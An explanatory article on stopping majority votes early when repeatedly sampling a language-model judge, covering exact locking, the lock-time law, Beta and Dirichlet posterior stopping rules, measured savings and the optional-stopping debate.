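# Adaptive early stopping when majority-voting over sampled language-model judgements

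## What does it mean to stop a majority vote early?

A large language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from candidates weighted by probability. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest token, and at higher values it picks others more often. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, and sometimes different conclusions. Developers who use a model as a judge ask it to assess something, such as another model's answer, and return a verdict like "pass" or "fail". Because the verdict can vary, many of them ask several times and take the majority. With adaptive early stopping, the developer counts the verdicts as they arrive and stops asking once the majority looks settled, so clear cases need few calls to the model.

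### Self-consistency and the repeated judge

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the underlying method, self-consistency, which samples one model several times on the same question and returns the most frequent answer. They prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled responses at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and counted only the final answers. With 40 responses per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the GSM8K grade-school maths problems, compared with 56.5% for a single response generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. Weighting each answer by the probability of the response that led to it gave 74.1% at best, no better than a plain count.

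Their explanation was that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. This helps less when a judge has only two possible verdicts. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, but a pass/fail question has only one, so all the wrong votes go to the same verdict.

To take a majority vote from a language-model judge, a developer sends the same prompt, with the same material and criteria, several times at non-zero temperature. A program reads one verdict from each response and counts it as a vote, and the most frequent verdict wins. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did on average. Turning sampling off to remove the variation lowered accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that voting helps, with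 diminishing returns, and suggested three to five votes as a starting range.

Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably make a judge repeat its verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, 50 comparisons ten times each at temperature zero. The judge returned the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them. On the other ten comparisons, two runs picked at random disagreed about a third of the time.

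Two similar practices are easy to confuse with this one. The first is polling a heterogeneous jury, made up of different models, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) distinguishes from a homogeneous jury, meaning one judge sampled repeatedly. Self-consistency uses a homogeneous jury. The second is voting without a majority rule. The evaluators in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) call a judge up to five times, report "fail" only if every call returns "fail", and stop at the first other verdict. Stopping early is trivial there because one dissenting vote settles the result, whereas in a majority vote the developer has to judge whether a lead will last.

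### What a fixed number of votes gets wrong

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed number of votes fails in two ways. When nearly all responses agree, the first few already give the answer and the rest only add computation. When responses are split, the majority may be close to a guess even after all the votes are counted. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the first adaptive rule for self-consistency, illustrates the contrast with ten votes over three answers. There is good reason to stop if the counts are 8, 1 and 1, and to continue if they are 4, 4 and 2, but a fixed budget of 40 would require 30 more votes in both cases.

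*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much the number of votes needed differs between tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged which of two responses was better on 29 tasks, voting 50 times each per task. On 14 steady tasks, an average of 2.9% of votes went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the 15 unsteady ones. Yagubyan then drew sets of votes from the 50 and counted how often their majority matched the 50-vote verdict. Three votes were enough for a 95% match on the steady tasks. The unsteady tasks needed 15 votes for a 90% match, and even 50 did not reach 95%. Averaged over all the tasks, 11 votes gave a 95% match, but a developer who always used 11 would collect more votes than necessary on the steady tasks and too few on the unsteady ones.

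The proportions are a poor guide to other work because the study is small, both judges are older, inexpensive models from one company, and Yagubyan chose response pairs that were close in quality, which inflates the share of hard cases. The split into two very different groups is more robust, and Ayyagari's 40 steady comparisons and ten wavering ones fit it.

Raising the fixed number of samples is a poor remedy. Liu and colleagues simulated votes with ten possible answers, where the two most likely were at most five percentage points apart. Even with 200 samples, the majority answer was not the most likely one in 21% to 33% of runs.

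### Three things an early verdict can differ from

Suppose a judge must return "pass" or "fail". On each call it gives its more likely verdict with probability θ (theta), which lies between one half and one, and the other verdict with probability 1 − θ. The developer sets a cap of 16 votes per question, and a stopping rule determines, after each vote or batch of votes, whether to draw more. If sampling stops after three votes, all "pass", whether that was a mistake depends on which of three things we compare the "pass" verdict with.

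The first is the full-cap vote, the majority verdict that all 16 votes would have produced. (The votes could split 8–8, so the developer also needs to set a tie rule in advance.) An early verdict that differs from the full-cap vote is called a changed verdict.

The second is the mode, the verdict the model is most likely to give on this question. It depends on the model and the prompt, and the majority verdict approaches it as votes accumulate. A minority stop is a stop on any verdict other than the mode. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the whole procedure as using a number of samples to estimate the most likely answer. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) designs its stopping rule to identify that answer with a chosen probability.

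The third is the correct verdict, and an early verdict that differs from it is wrong. The vote count does not directly show whether a verdict is correct. *CITE* (2026) develops a method for certifying that an answer is the mode, and stresses that such a certificate describes the model's responses without establishing that they are correct.

The full-cap vote, the mode and the correct verdict can all differ if the judge has a third option, "unclear". Suppose the judge returns "pass" with probability 0.45, "fail" with 0.40 and "unclear" with 0.15, and the correct verdict is "unclear". Sixteen votes can come out as eight "fail", six "pass" and two "unclear". The full-cap vote is then "fail" and the mode is "pass", so any early verdict can match only one of the three.

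| Early verdict | Changed verdict? | Minority stop? | Wrong verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pass" | yes | no | yes |
| "fail" | no | yes | yes |
| "unclear" | yes | yes | no |

With only "pass" and "fail" available, at least two of the three references must coincide, but one kind of failure can still occur without another. Suppose θ is 0.6 and "pass" is the mode, but the first three votes are all "fail". A rule that stops there has made a minority stop. If it had continued to 16 votes, "fail" would still have won 43% of the time, "pass" would have won 35% of the time, and the remaining 22% would have been ties. Checking the rule only against the full-cap vote would therefore miss a large share of its minority stops, because the full-cap vote is itself a sample and can differ from the mode.

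The comparisons also require different data. Drawing the remaining votes gives the full-cap vote. Further sampling can only estimate the mode, though the estimate tends to improve with more samples. The correct verdict has to come from a source outside the model, such as a human label.

More votes prevent minority stops, but they can make a wrong verdict more likely. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) shows that adding votes reduces the chance of error exponentially when the correct answer is the mode, but can amplify the error when a wrong answer is the mode. In the pass/fail example with θ = 0.9 and a wrong mode, a single vote is wrong 90% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 97.2% of the time. A stopping rule cannot distinguish a shared error, where most samples agree on a wrong verdict, from an easy question.

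### The margin

How hard it is to find the mode depends on the margin, which is the probability of the mode minus that of the runner-up. (Li and Long use "modal margin" for a different quantity, the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, which is negative when the mode is wrong.) With two verdicts, the margin is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, so it is 0.8 when θ is 0.9 and 0.2 when θ is 0.6.

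Count each vote for the mode as +1 and each vote against it as −1. The running total is then the mode's lead, the difference between the two counts. On average each vote adds the margin to it, so after 16 votes the expected lead is 12.8 for θ = 0.9 and 3.2 for θ = 0.6. Chance scatters the lead around that value, with a standard deviation of 2.4 votes in the first case and 3.9 in the second. A lead of 12.8 give or take 2.4 is almost never negative. A lead of 3.2 give or take 3.9 often is. The binomial distribution gives the exact chances that the mode holds a strict majority:

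| Votes drawn | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 71.6% |

At θ = 0.6, 16 votes fail to produce a majority for the judge's more likely verdict 28.4% of the time. Almost half of these cases are ties, and the rest are majorities for the other verdict. The first judge needs three votes to have more than a 95% chance of a majority for its more likely verdict, while the second needs about 67, roughly four times the 16-vote cap.

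The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, while its random variation grows only with the square root of that number. When the margin is small, the number of votes needed is therefore roughly proportional to one over the margin squared, so halving the margin about quadruples the votes needed. No stopping rule can avoid this. For the two-answer case, Liu and colleagues prove that any sequential rule guaranteed to find the mode with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever answer that is, needs on average at least a constant times ln(1/δ) divided by the squared margin.

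A developer who knew θ could look up how many votes to take. In practice, the votes are the only evidence about θ, and the same votes are more reliable at some values of θ than at others. If a rule stops when the first three votes agree, about one in 730 of those stops is a minority stop when θ is 0.9, and nearly one in four is when θ is 0.6. The first three votes agree less often when θ is 0.6 (28% of runs, against 73%), which offers some protection, but the rule will still make most of its minority stops on questions where the margin is small.

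### Independent draws on one question

These calculations multiply probabilities from one vote to the next, which is valid only if the votes on a question are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Researchers usually assume they are. Liu and colleagues compare sampling votes to drawing coloured balls from a bag and putting each one back. To meet this assumption in practice, each call must use the same prompt and model version and have no access to earlier verdicts.

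According to Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, the assumption is sound for responses sampled separately from one fixed prompt. It fails when several responses share an opening passage that the model sampled only once, because a bad opening then affects all of them. It also fails if the provider caches a response and returns it again, since the second copy is not a new vote. Ayyagari could not rule out occasional caching in his own runs, and notes that it would make a judge look more consistent than it is. Deliberate variation does no harm if it is random on every call. Yagubyan randomized which response came first each time, so the votes were still draws from one distribution, a mixture of the two orders, though its mode may differ from the mode for either order alone.

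The assumption applies to each question separately and does not specify how θ varies between questions. Here θ is the probability of the judge's favoured verdict, which may not be the right one. Suppose a judge's votes are correct 70% of the time over a large test set. That could mean a 70% chance of a correct vote on every question, or a 90% chance on three quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Votes on the same question are independent in both cases. In the second case, however, votes pooled over the whole set are correlated, because a judge that is wrong once on a question is likely to be wrong on it again. This limits how much accuracy further votes can add.

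## When can no remaining vote change the result?

A developer can stop early without assuming that votes are independent if the leading verdict would win even if every remaining vote went to its strongest rival. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, call this exact locking. It always returns the same verdict as the full-cap vote, but that guarantee limits the savings to at most half of the calls.

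### The locking condition

Suppose r votes remain before the cap. The worst thing that can happen to the leading verdict is that all r of them go to one rival, which reduces its lead over that rival by r. If some lead is left, the leader still wins. If the lead falls to exactly zero, the tie rule decides. The leader is therefore safe from a rival when

- its lead is at least r, if it would win a tie with that rival;
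- its lead is at least r + 1, if it would lose the tie.

The result is fixed once no rival can still win. If a coin toss settles ties, the leader must be at least r + 1 votes ahead of every rival, where r is the number of votes remaining.

Suppose the pass/fail judge has a cap of 16 votes and ties go to "pass". If the first eight votes are all "pass", the lead is eight with eight votes remaining, and the result is locked because the worst outcome is an 8–8 tie, which "pass" wins. If the first eight votes are all "fail", eight "pass" votes could still force a tie, so the result is not locked until the ninth "fail" vote.

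With two verdicts, opposing votes do not change these numbers. A vote for the other side reduces the lead by one, but it also uses up one of the remaining votes. "Pass" therefore locks on its eighth vote and "fail" on its ninth, even if that vote comes on the sixteenth call.

When there are three or more possible verdicts, the leader can lock with fewer votes because the other votes are split among its rivals. Suppose the judge can also return "unclear", and after 11 votes the counts are seven "pass", two "fail" and two "unclear". Five votes remain and "pass" leads each rival by five, so it has locked with fewer than half of the 16 votes allowed. A simpler rule, which stops only when one verdict holds more than half of the 16, would need two more "pass" votes. On multiple-choice questions, Li and Li found that this simpler rule saved 22% of calls, compared with 28% for the exact condition.

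### Unseen answers and unreadable responses

A fixed list of verdicts includes every possible rival to the leader, but when the answer can be any number or phrase, one that has not yet appeared could still win. Such an answer can collect at most the r remaining votes, so the developer also requires the leader's count to be greater than r. With a cap of 16, this means the result is locked after nine identical answers rather than eight, since after eight the other eight votes could all go to a new answer that wins the tie. Li and Li prove that the extra condition never delays the stop by more than one call.

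A response with no readable verdict uses up a call without adding a vote, so fewer votes remain that could go to other verdicts. If two of the judge's 16 calls fail this way early, "pass" locks on its seventh vote instead of its eighth.

### What the guarantee covers

The argument covers every possible sequence of remaining votes, however likely each one is. The guarantee therefore holds even if the votes are correlated, the provider returns cached copies, or the developer switches to another model or prompt partway through in response to earlier votes. It requires only that each call adds at most one vote and that earlier votes, the tie rule and the cap do not change. A method that reweights earlier votes at the end needs a separate proof.

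When the possible verdicts are known, no rule can stop before the lock and always reproduce the full-cap vote. Before the lock, the leader wins if it receives all the remaining votes, and some rival wins if that rival receives them all. A rule that stops at this point must return one verdict without knowing the remaining votes, so it would be wrong in at least one of these cases. Stopping sooner therefore requires an assumption about future votes. Statistical rules make such assumptions, which saves more calls but changes some verdicts.

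Exact locking therefore always gives the same verdict as the full-cap vote, even when that verdict is wrong. At θ = 0.6, both reach the judge's less likely verdict in 14% to 28% of runs with a cap of 16 votes, depending on how ties are broken. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 90% of the time, that verdict locks after nine or ten votes on average. In Li and Li's multiple-choice data, the full 16-call vote was right in 42% of cases, so most of the results that locking preserved were wrong.

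The rule can also require extra calls just to choose between two wrong verdicts. Suppose the counts after 12 votes are six "fail", five "pass" and one "unclear", and "unclear" is correct. With four votes left, "unclear" can reach only five, so it cannot win. Sampling must still continue because "pass" could overtake "fail".

### Deterministic curtailment

The idea is much older than language models. It is called deterministic curtailment in sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the data determine when sampling stops, and Li and Li cite work on it from 1963. The closest classical problem is finding the most probable of several categories from repeated draws, which is also the purpose of a majority vote. *A Single-Sample Multiple-Decision Procedure for Selecting the Multinomial Event* (Bechhofer, Elmaghraby and Morse, 1959) proposed a procedure with a fixed number of draws.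 The experimenter chooses a target probability of selecting the right category, and the smallest ratio of the highest category probability to the second highest at which the procedure must meet that target.

Bechhofer and Kulkarni later studied a curtailed version, which Chen (1992), in *Truncated Selection Procedures for the Most Probable Event*, describes as stopping once one category's count guarantees its selection. Chen's condition is the locking inequality, which compares the leading count with the runner-up's count plus the draws left.

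Much of this literature aims to preserve the probability of a correct choice. *Equal probability of correct selection for Bernoulli selection procedures* reports that "strong" curtailment achieves the same probability as "weak" curtailment with no more observations, and usually many fewer. A developer who wants to reproduce the full-cap vote needs a stronger guarantee, because two procedures can be right equally often and still disagree on individual questions.

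Chen's own procedure saves more draws by giving up exact agreement. It also stops when any category reaches a set count or a set lead. For three categories, a probability ratio of three and a 95% target, it needs about 9.8 draws on average in the least favourable case, compared with 17 for the fixed-size procedure.

### The lock-time law

How much exact locking saves depends on the margin, and here independence matters again. Let B be the cap and m the margin. After N independent votes, the mode leads its runner-up by about mN, and B − N votes remain. The result locks at about the point where these are equal:

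mN = B − N, so N = B / (1 + m).

The share of calls saved is then m / (1 + m). Li and Li prove that the actual share approaches this value as the cap grows. If two verdicts tie for most likely, the saving shrinks towards zero. If the judge always returns the same verdict, the saving approaches one half. No sequence of votes can save more than half, because another verdict could still catch up until half of the capped number of calls has been made.

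For the pass/fail judge, the saving is 44% at θ = 0.9 (a margin of 0.8) and 17% at θ = 0.6 (a margin of 0.2). The tie rule shifts these figures at a cap of 16, as a direct calculation from the binomial distribution shows:

| Share of calls saved | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for large caps | 44% | 17% |
| Cap of 16, mode wins ties | 44% | 20% |
| Cap of 16, mode loses ties | 38% | 15% |

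Even at θ = 0.9, the rule uses nine or ten votes on average, although three give the mode a 97% chance of a majority. The extra votes are needed to be certain of the result that the full cap of votes would give.

The locking point varies by chance, and Li and Li show that its variance is close to Bσ² / (1 + m)³ when the cap B is large, where σ² is the sum of the probabilities of the mode and the runner-up, minus m². With a cap of 1,024, the result locks at about vote 569 when θ is 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 8 votes, and at about vote 853 when θ is 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 24.

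### Measured savings

Li and Li collected all 16 votes for each question, then replayed them to find where the rule would have stopped. Five small open models (Qwen3.5 at three sizes, Gemma-4-E2B and Ministral-3-3B) answered 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with two runs of 16 votes per model and question. The same models answered 250 school maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, and the replay used four runs each.

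| | MMLU-Pro | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of 16 votes | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Calls saved | 28.35% | 30.26% |
| Average calls used | 11.46 | 11.16 |
| Locked by call 9 | 33.85% | 47.10% |
| Not locked before call 16 | 8.85% | 12.14% |
| Changed verdicts | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the proof, so they confirm that the program applied the rule correctly. The savings are empirical and depend on how consistent the models are. With the larger Qwen3.5-27B answering the same MMLU-Pro questions, the result was locked by call 9 in 75% of runs, and stopping early saved 38.6% of calls.

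To test the law at larger caps, Li and Li used a public collection with 10,000 responses per problem from two older models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They estimated each problem's answer probabilities from 2,000 responses and divided the other 8,000 into separate runs. On 127 GSM8K problems, raising the cap from 16 to 1,024 increased the saving from 34.9% to 39.6% for the smaller model and from 41.4% to 47.1% for the larger one. On 128 harder problems from the MATH benchmark, where the models were less consistent, the savings levelled off at 15.8% for the smaller model and 26.3% for the larger one. The law's predictions were within 0.13 percentage points of the observed savings at every cap. This strongly supports the law when responses are separate samples from one fixed prompt, as it assumes.

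To predict savings, a developer should apply the formula to each question and then average the results. The smaller model's average margin on the MATH problems was 0.24. Putting that average into the formula gives a saving of 19%, well above the observed 15.8%, because the saving rises more slowly as the margin grows.

None of these tasks involved judging. For a rough comparison, 2.9% of the votes by Yagubyan's judges went against the majority on steady tasks, and 23.6% did on unsteady ones. Those averages imply margins of about 0.94 and 0.53, so stopping early would save at most about 49% and 35% of the votes.

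The same rule works when the votes come from different models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, polled up to nine models on five question-answering benchmarks. Stopping once no remaining vote could change the result reduced the average number of calls from 9.00 to 6.32 when the models voted in random order. The average fell to 5.84 when the models that had most often agreed with the final answer on similar questions voted first. Average accuracy was 87.01% in all three cases.

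One result in that paper conflicts with its theorem. The error analysis lists one algebra question and seven graduate-level science questions on which an early stop gave a wrong answer that the full vote would have corrected. The paper's stopping rule makes this impossible if both results come from the same nine responses. The two analyses may have used different responses, or the program may not have followed the stated rule, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

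### Tokens and request time

Locking can save a smaller share of tokens than of calls, because hard questions tend to produce longer responses and lock later. Li and Li tested this on 100 maths problems, with a cap of 32, using two models that write long reasoning before they answer. Locking saved 45.1% of calls but 41.9% of generated tokens for Qwen3-14B, and 44.1% of calls but 40.6% of tokens for Qwen3-8B. The votes were nearly unanimous in almost all of these runs, so the test provides little evidence about contested questions.

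Time savings depend on how the developer sends the calls. Li and Li also ran the rule live on 32 MMLU-Pro questions. When each call waited for the previous one, the rule reduced request time by 26.2% for Qwen3.5-2B and 36.6% for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with making all 16 calls in the same way. With calls in batches of four, the reductions were 14.4% and 19.7%. They were smaller partly because calls are rounded up to a full batch, so a result that locks on the ninth vote still uses 12 calls. In a further test with 48 new inputs for each of three tasks, the rule reduced request time by 9.6% to 21.6% with batches of four.

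Sending all 16 calls at once was even faster, taking less than half as long as locking with batches of four in that three-task test, though it saved no calls. A developer who cares only about waiting time may therefore have no reason to stop early.

Early stopping can be faster than a full parallel vote when the models differ in speed, because the full vote has to wait for the slowest model. Liu, Yao and colleagues calculated response times for their nine-model jury on algebra problems. They sent the first five calls together, because no answer can lock before the fifth vote, then added models one at a time if needed. This took 14.2 seconds per question, compared with 26.3 seconds for all nine in parallel. With a single judge and a cap of 16 calls, the developer can similarly send the first eight together without wasting any, because the result never locks before the eighth call.

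## How does a Beta-posterior rule decide that the majority is settled?

Exact locking needs at least eight of the 16 votes, even when every vote agrees. Four "pass" votes in a row make it unlikely that "fail" is the judge's more probable verdict, so a developer who accepts a small risk of error could stop there. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, quantifies that risk. It uses the votes to estimate which answer probabilities are plausible, and stops once the leading answer is very likely to be the judge's most probable answer.

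### From vote counts to a probability

The method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a vote and add it to the count for its answer.
2. Combine the counts with a prior, which describes how plausible each set of answer probabilities was before any votes arrived. The prior here is uniform, so every possible set starts out equally plausible.
3. Compute the posterior probability (the probability given the votes) that the leading answer is the mode.
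4. Stop and return the leader if this probability is above a threshold. Otherwise draw another vote, unless the cap has been reached.

Aggarwal and colleagues set the threshold at 0.95 and, on reasoning tasks, the cap at 40.

Suppose there are m possible answers with unknown probabilities p₁ to pₘ, and the votes so far give them counts v₁ to vₘ, with the leader listed first. The chance of drawing those votes is proportional to p₁^v₁ × p₂^v₂ × … × pₘ^vₘ. A uniform prior leaves this expression unchanged. Scaled to a total of one, it is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of proportions that add up to one. Its parameters are the counts plus one: v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1 and so on. The program then integrates this distribution over every set of probabilities in which p₁ is the largest, which gives

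P(p₁ > all other pᵢ | votes).

This integral has to be computed numerically, which took about 101 milliseconds per check in the paper's timings. That is short compared with a call to a language model. A simpler version took 0.03 milliseconds with similar results and became the standard form of the method.

### Comparing only the top two answers

The simpler version considers only the leader and the runner-up. Let x be the leader's share of their combined probability, p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). The leader is ahead if x is greater than one half. Under the uniform prior, x follows a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1, so the posterior probability that the leader is ahead is

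∫ x^v₁ (1 − x)^v₂ dx / B(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1), integrated from ½ to 1,

where B, the Beta function, is the constant that makes the whole distribution add up to one. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out this derivation in full. The formula that Aggarwal and colleagues print leaves out the constant. After four unanimous votes it gives 0.19 instead of 0.97, so a developer working from the paper needs to put the constant back.

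With two possible verdicts, the Beta and Dirichlet rules are identical. With more, the Beta comparison is still exact for the top two, because a Dirichlet distribution restricted to two answers is a Beta distribution. *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses this fact in its analysis of stopping times. The Beta rule, however, ignores the possibility that a third answer is the mode. Suppose the counts for "pass", "fail" and "unclear" are six, one and one. The Beta rule gives 0.965 and stops, while the Dirichlet rule allows for either rival being the true mode, so it gives 0.935 and draws another vote.

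The Dirichlet rule needs a value for m, the number of possible answers. The paper uses the number of different answers seen so far, which gives no probability to an answer that has not yet appeared. A developer whose judge has a fixed list of verdicts can set m to the length of that list. With three verdicts, four unanimous votes then give a probability of 0.942, which is below the threshold, so the rule needs a fifth unanimous vote to stop.

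For open-ended answers, Aggarwal and colleagues tested a variant based on the Chinese restaurant process, a model in which new categories can keep appearing. After n votes, of which nᵢ went to answer i, the next vote repeats that answer with probability nᵢ / (n + α) and introduces a new answer with probability α / (n + α). The program draws 100 plausible values of α, based on how many different answers have appeared so far. For each value, it runs 1,000 simulations that continue the voting to a total of 40 votes, and counts how often the current leader still wins. This variant performed about as well as the Beta rule, but took about 95 milliseconds per check.

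The paper also adapts the rule to generated programs, which can agree on some test cases and differ on others. The adapted rule computes a posterior for each test case and stops sampling when the geometric mean of these posteriors passes the threshold. Using it for a judge with several pass/fail criteria would also require checking each criterion individually. If nine criteria have posteriors of 0.999 and a tenth has 0.65, the geometric mean is 0.957, and sampling stops with the tenth criterion still unsettled.

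### What the posterior predicts

The main text of the paper describes the posterior as the probability that the leader would win again if the same number of votes were drawn afresh. The derivation in its appendix computes something else, the probability that the leader is the mode. The restaurant-process variant estimates a third quantity, the chance that the leader wins the full-cap vote. After four "pass" votes from a pass/fail judge, a uniform prior gives three different figures:

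| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Pass" is the mode | 96.9% |
| "Pass" has a strict majority after 16 votes | 98.0% |
| "Pass" wins a strict majority of four fresh votes | 83.3% |

The 16-vote figure is the highest because the four votes already drawn count towards that result. The figure for fresh votes is much lower, mostly because four votes can tie.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), which runs the Beta rule alongside a second stopping test, interprets the posterior as the chance that the leader stays ahead after unlimited further sampling. This is equivalent to the appendix's definition, since unlimited votes would reveal the mode. The 0.95 threshold is therefore meant to limit how often sampling stops with a minority answer in the lead, not how often stopping early changes the verdict.

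### The stopping boundary for two verdicts

A developer can work out the boundary by hand, because the Beta integral equals a coin-tossing probability. If n votes have split v₁ to v₂, the posterior probability that the leader is *not* the mode equals the chance of getting at most v₂ heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin:

1 − posterior = P(Binomial(n + 1, ½) ≤ v₂).

After three unanimous votes, the chance of no heads in four tosses of a fair coin is 1/16, so the posterior is 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.938, just too low to stop. A fourth unanimous vote reduces the chance to 1/32 and raises the posterior to 0.969. At 5–1 the posterior is only 0.938. At 6–1 the chance of at most one head in eight tosses is (1 + 8)/256 ≈ 0.035, so the posterior is 0.965.

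| Counts at the stop | Votes drawn | Lead | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 4 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 6–1 | 7 | 5 | 0.965 |
| 8–2 | 10 | 6 | 0.967 |
| 9–3 | 12 | 6 | 0.954 |
| 11–4 | 15 | 7 | 0.962 |

The rule can stop before a cap of 16 only at these points. The lead it requires grows from four votes to seven, because chance alone produces larger leads as votes accumulate. The share of the votes the leader needs falls over the same range, from 100% to 73%.

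Aggarwal and colleagues preferred a posterior to a rule based on the share alone because two identical answers are unanimous but leave considerable uncertainty. A share-only rule would treat 2–0 as stronger evidence than 11–4. The posterior at 2–0 is 0.875. In their ten-vote example, the Beta rule gives 0.989 for counts of 8, 1 and 1, and exactly 0.5 for 4, 4 and 2.

### How often the rule stops on the minority verdict

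At θ = 0.6, the chance that the judge's first four votes all go to its less likely verdict is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Even if they don't, the rule can still stop on that verdict later.

To find the total, we count the vote sequences that reach each stopping point without having stopped before. For a first stop at 6–1, the one dissenting vote must be among the first four, since otherwise sampling would have ended at 4–0. That leaves four sequences. The other stopping points have 18, 88 and 366 sequences. Multiplying each number by the probability of one such sequence gives the chance of a minority stop at that point:

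| Counts at the stop | Sequences | Chance of a minority stop here, θ = 0.6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 6–1 | 4 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 8–2 | 18 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 9–3 | 88 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 11–4 | 366 | 0.2% | 4.7% |

The total looks reassuringly close to 5%, but that is a coincidence of this value of θ. The same calculation for other judges gives very different results:

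| θ | Stops early on the mode | Stops early on the minority verdict | Reaches 16 votes | Share of early stops that are minority stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 68.6% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 34.3% | 4.7% | 61.0% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 62.9% | 1.1% | 35.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 99.2% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The last column matters most to a developer looking at a verdict the rule has just returned. At θ = 0.6, the rule stops early in only 39% of runs, but about one in eight of those early stops returns the less likely verdict. As θ approaches one half, the chance that a run stops early on the less likely verdict rises towards 14.4%, and such stops make up nearly half of all early stops.

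At θ = 0.6, stopping early adds less than half a percentage point to the error rate, because many of the runs that the Beta rule stops on the minority verdict would have ended there anyway. With a coin toss to settle ties, taking all 16 votes produces the less likely verdict 21.3% of the time, and the Beta rule produces it 21.7% of the time, counting both the minority stops and the runs that reach the cap.

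### What "95%" means

The threshold is meant to ensure that, averaged over many questions, at least 95% of early stops select the mode, the answer the judge is most likely to give. This holds only if the questions' answer probabilities follow the prior. Under the uniform prior, a pass/fail judge's probability of answering "pass" is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one.

We can check this guarantee by averaging the earlier calculation over the prior. With a cap of 16, the rule stops early on 71% of questions, and 3.4% of those stops are on the minority verdict. This error rate is below 5% because each vote moves the posterior by a whole step, which usually takes it above 0.95 rather than exactly to it.

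The error rate on a single question can be far above or below the average. Suppose θ is 0.9 on 80% of questions and 0.55 on the other 20%. About 2% of early stops then pick the minority answer, well within the 5% allowance. Almost all of these errors fall on the close questions, where 27% of early stops pick the minority answer. A good average can therefore hide a high error rate on the questions where the developer most needed more votes.

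Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may stop sampling when the majority is not stable. *CITE* groups Adaptive-Consistency with methods designed mainly to balance accuracy against compute, and excludes methods from its experiments if they have no proven limit on false certification.

### The dispute over repeated looking

The Beta rule checks the posterior after every vote. Statisticians call such repeated checking optional stopping, and they have argued for decades about whether it undermines the result.

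The frequentist objection is that every check is another opportunity to be misled by chance. Frequentists judge a rule by how often it errs when the true probabilities are fixed. At θ = 0.6, a developer who drew all 16 votes and applied the 0.95 threshold once would declare the minority verdict settled in 0.5% of runs. Checking after every vote raises this to 4.7%. More than half of these errors occur at the first possible stop, after only four votes.

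Clinical trials face the same problem when researchers check results before treating all the patients. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a two-treatment trial that stopped once the posterior probability that the new treatment was better exceeded 0.975. With 20 looks at the data, an ineffective treatment crossed that threshold about 13.5% of the time. They had to raise the threshold to about 0.998 to reduce that to 2.5%. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026) found a similar pattern with a 0.99 threshold and the uniform Beta prior that Adaptive-Consistency uses. The average false-positive rate rose from 1.02% with one look to 4.13% with nine.

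These trials measure errors when the two treatments are equally good. The closest equivalent for a judge is a question with θ barely above one half, so the trial figures are close to the worst case rather than typical.

Bayesians reply that the posterior already accounts for all the information in the votes. If the votes are four "pass" and no "fail", their probability is θ⁴ when "pass" is the mode, whether the developer planned to take exactly four votes or stopped because the votes agreed. The stopping rule adds no information about θ, so it drops out of the calculation. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) makes this argument for language-model evaluations. It presents a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute that stops testing once its estimate of a model's performance is precise enough. The paper justifies this with the Stopping Rule Principle, which holds that Bayesian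 conclusions are valid whatever rule ended the data collection.

A 2014 simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supports the reply. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes how Rouder generated data under two competing hypotheses and kept sampling until one was at least ten times as probable as the other, or until there were 25 observations. Among runs that ended with the same posterior odds, the two hypotheses had been true in that ratio, so stopping early had not distorted the odds.

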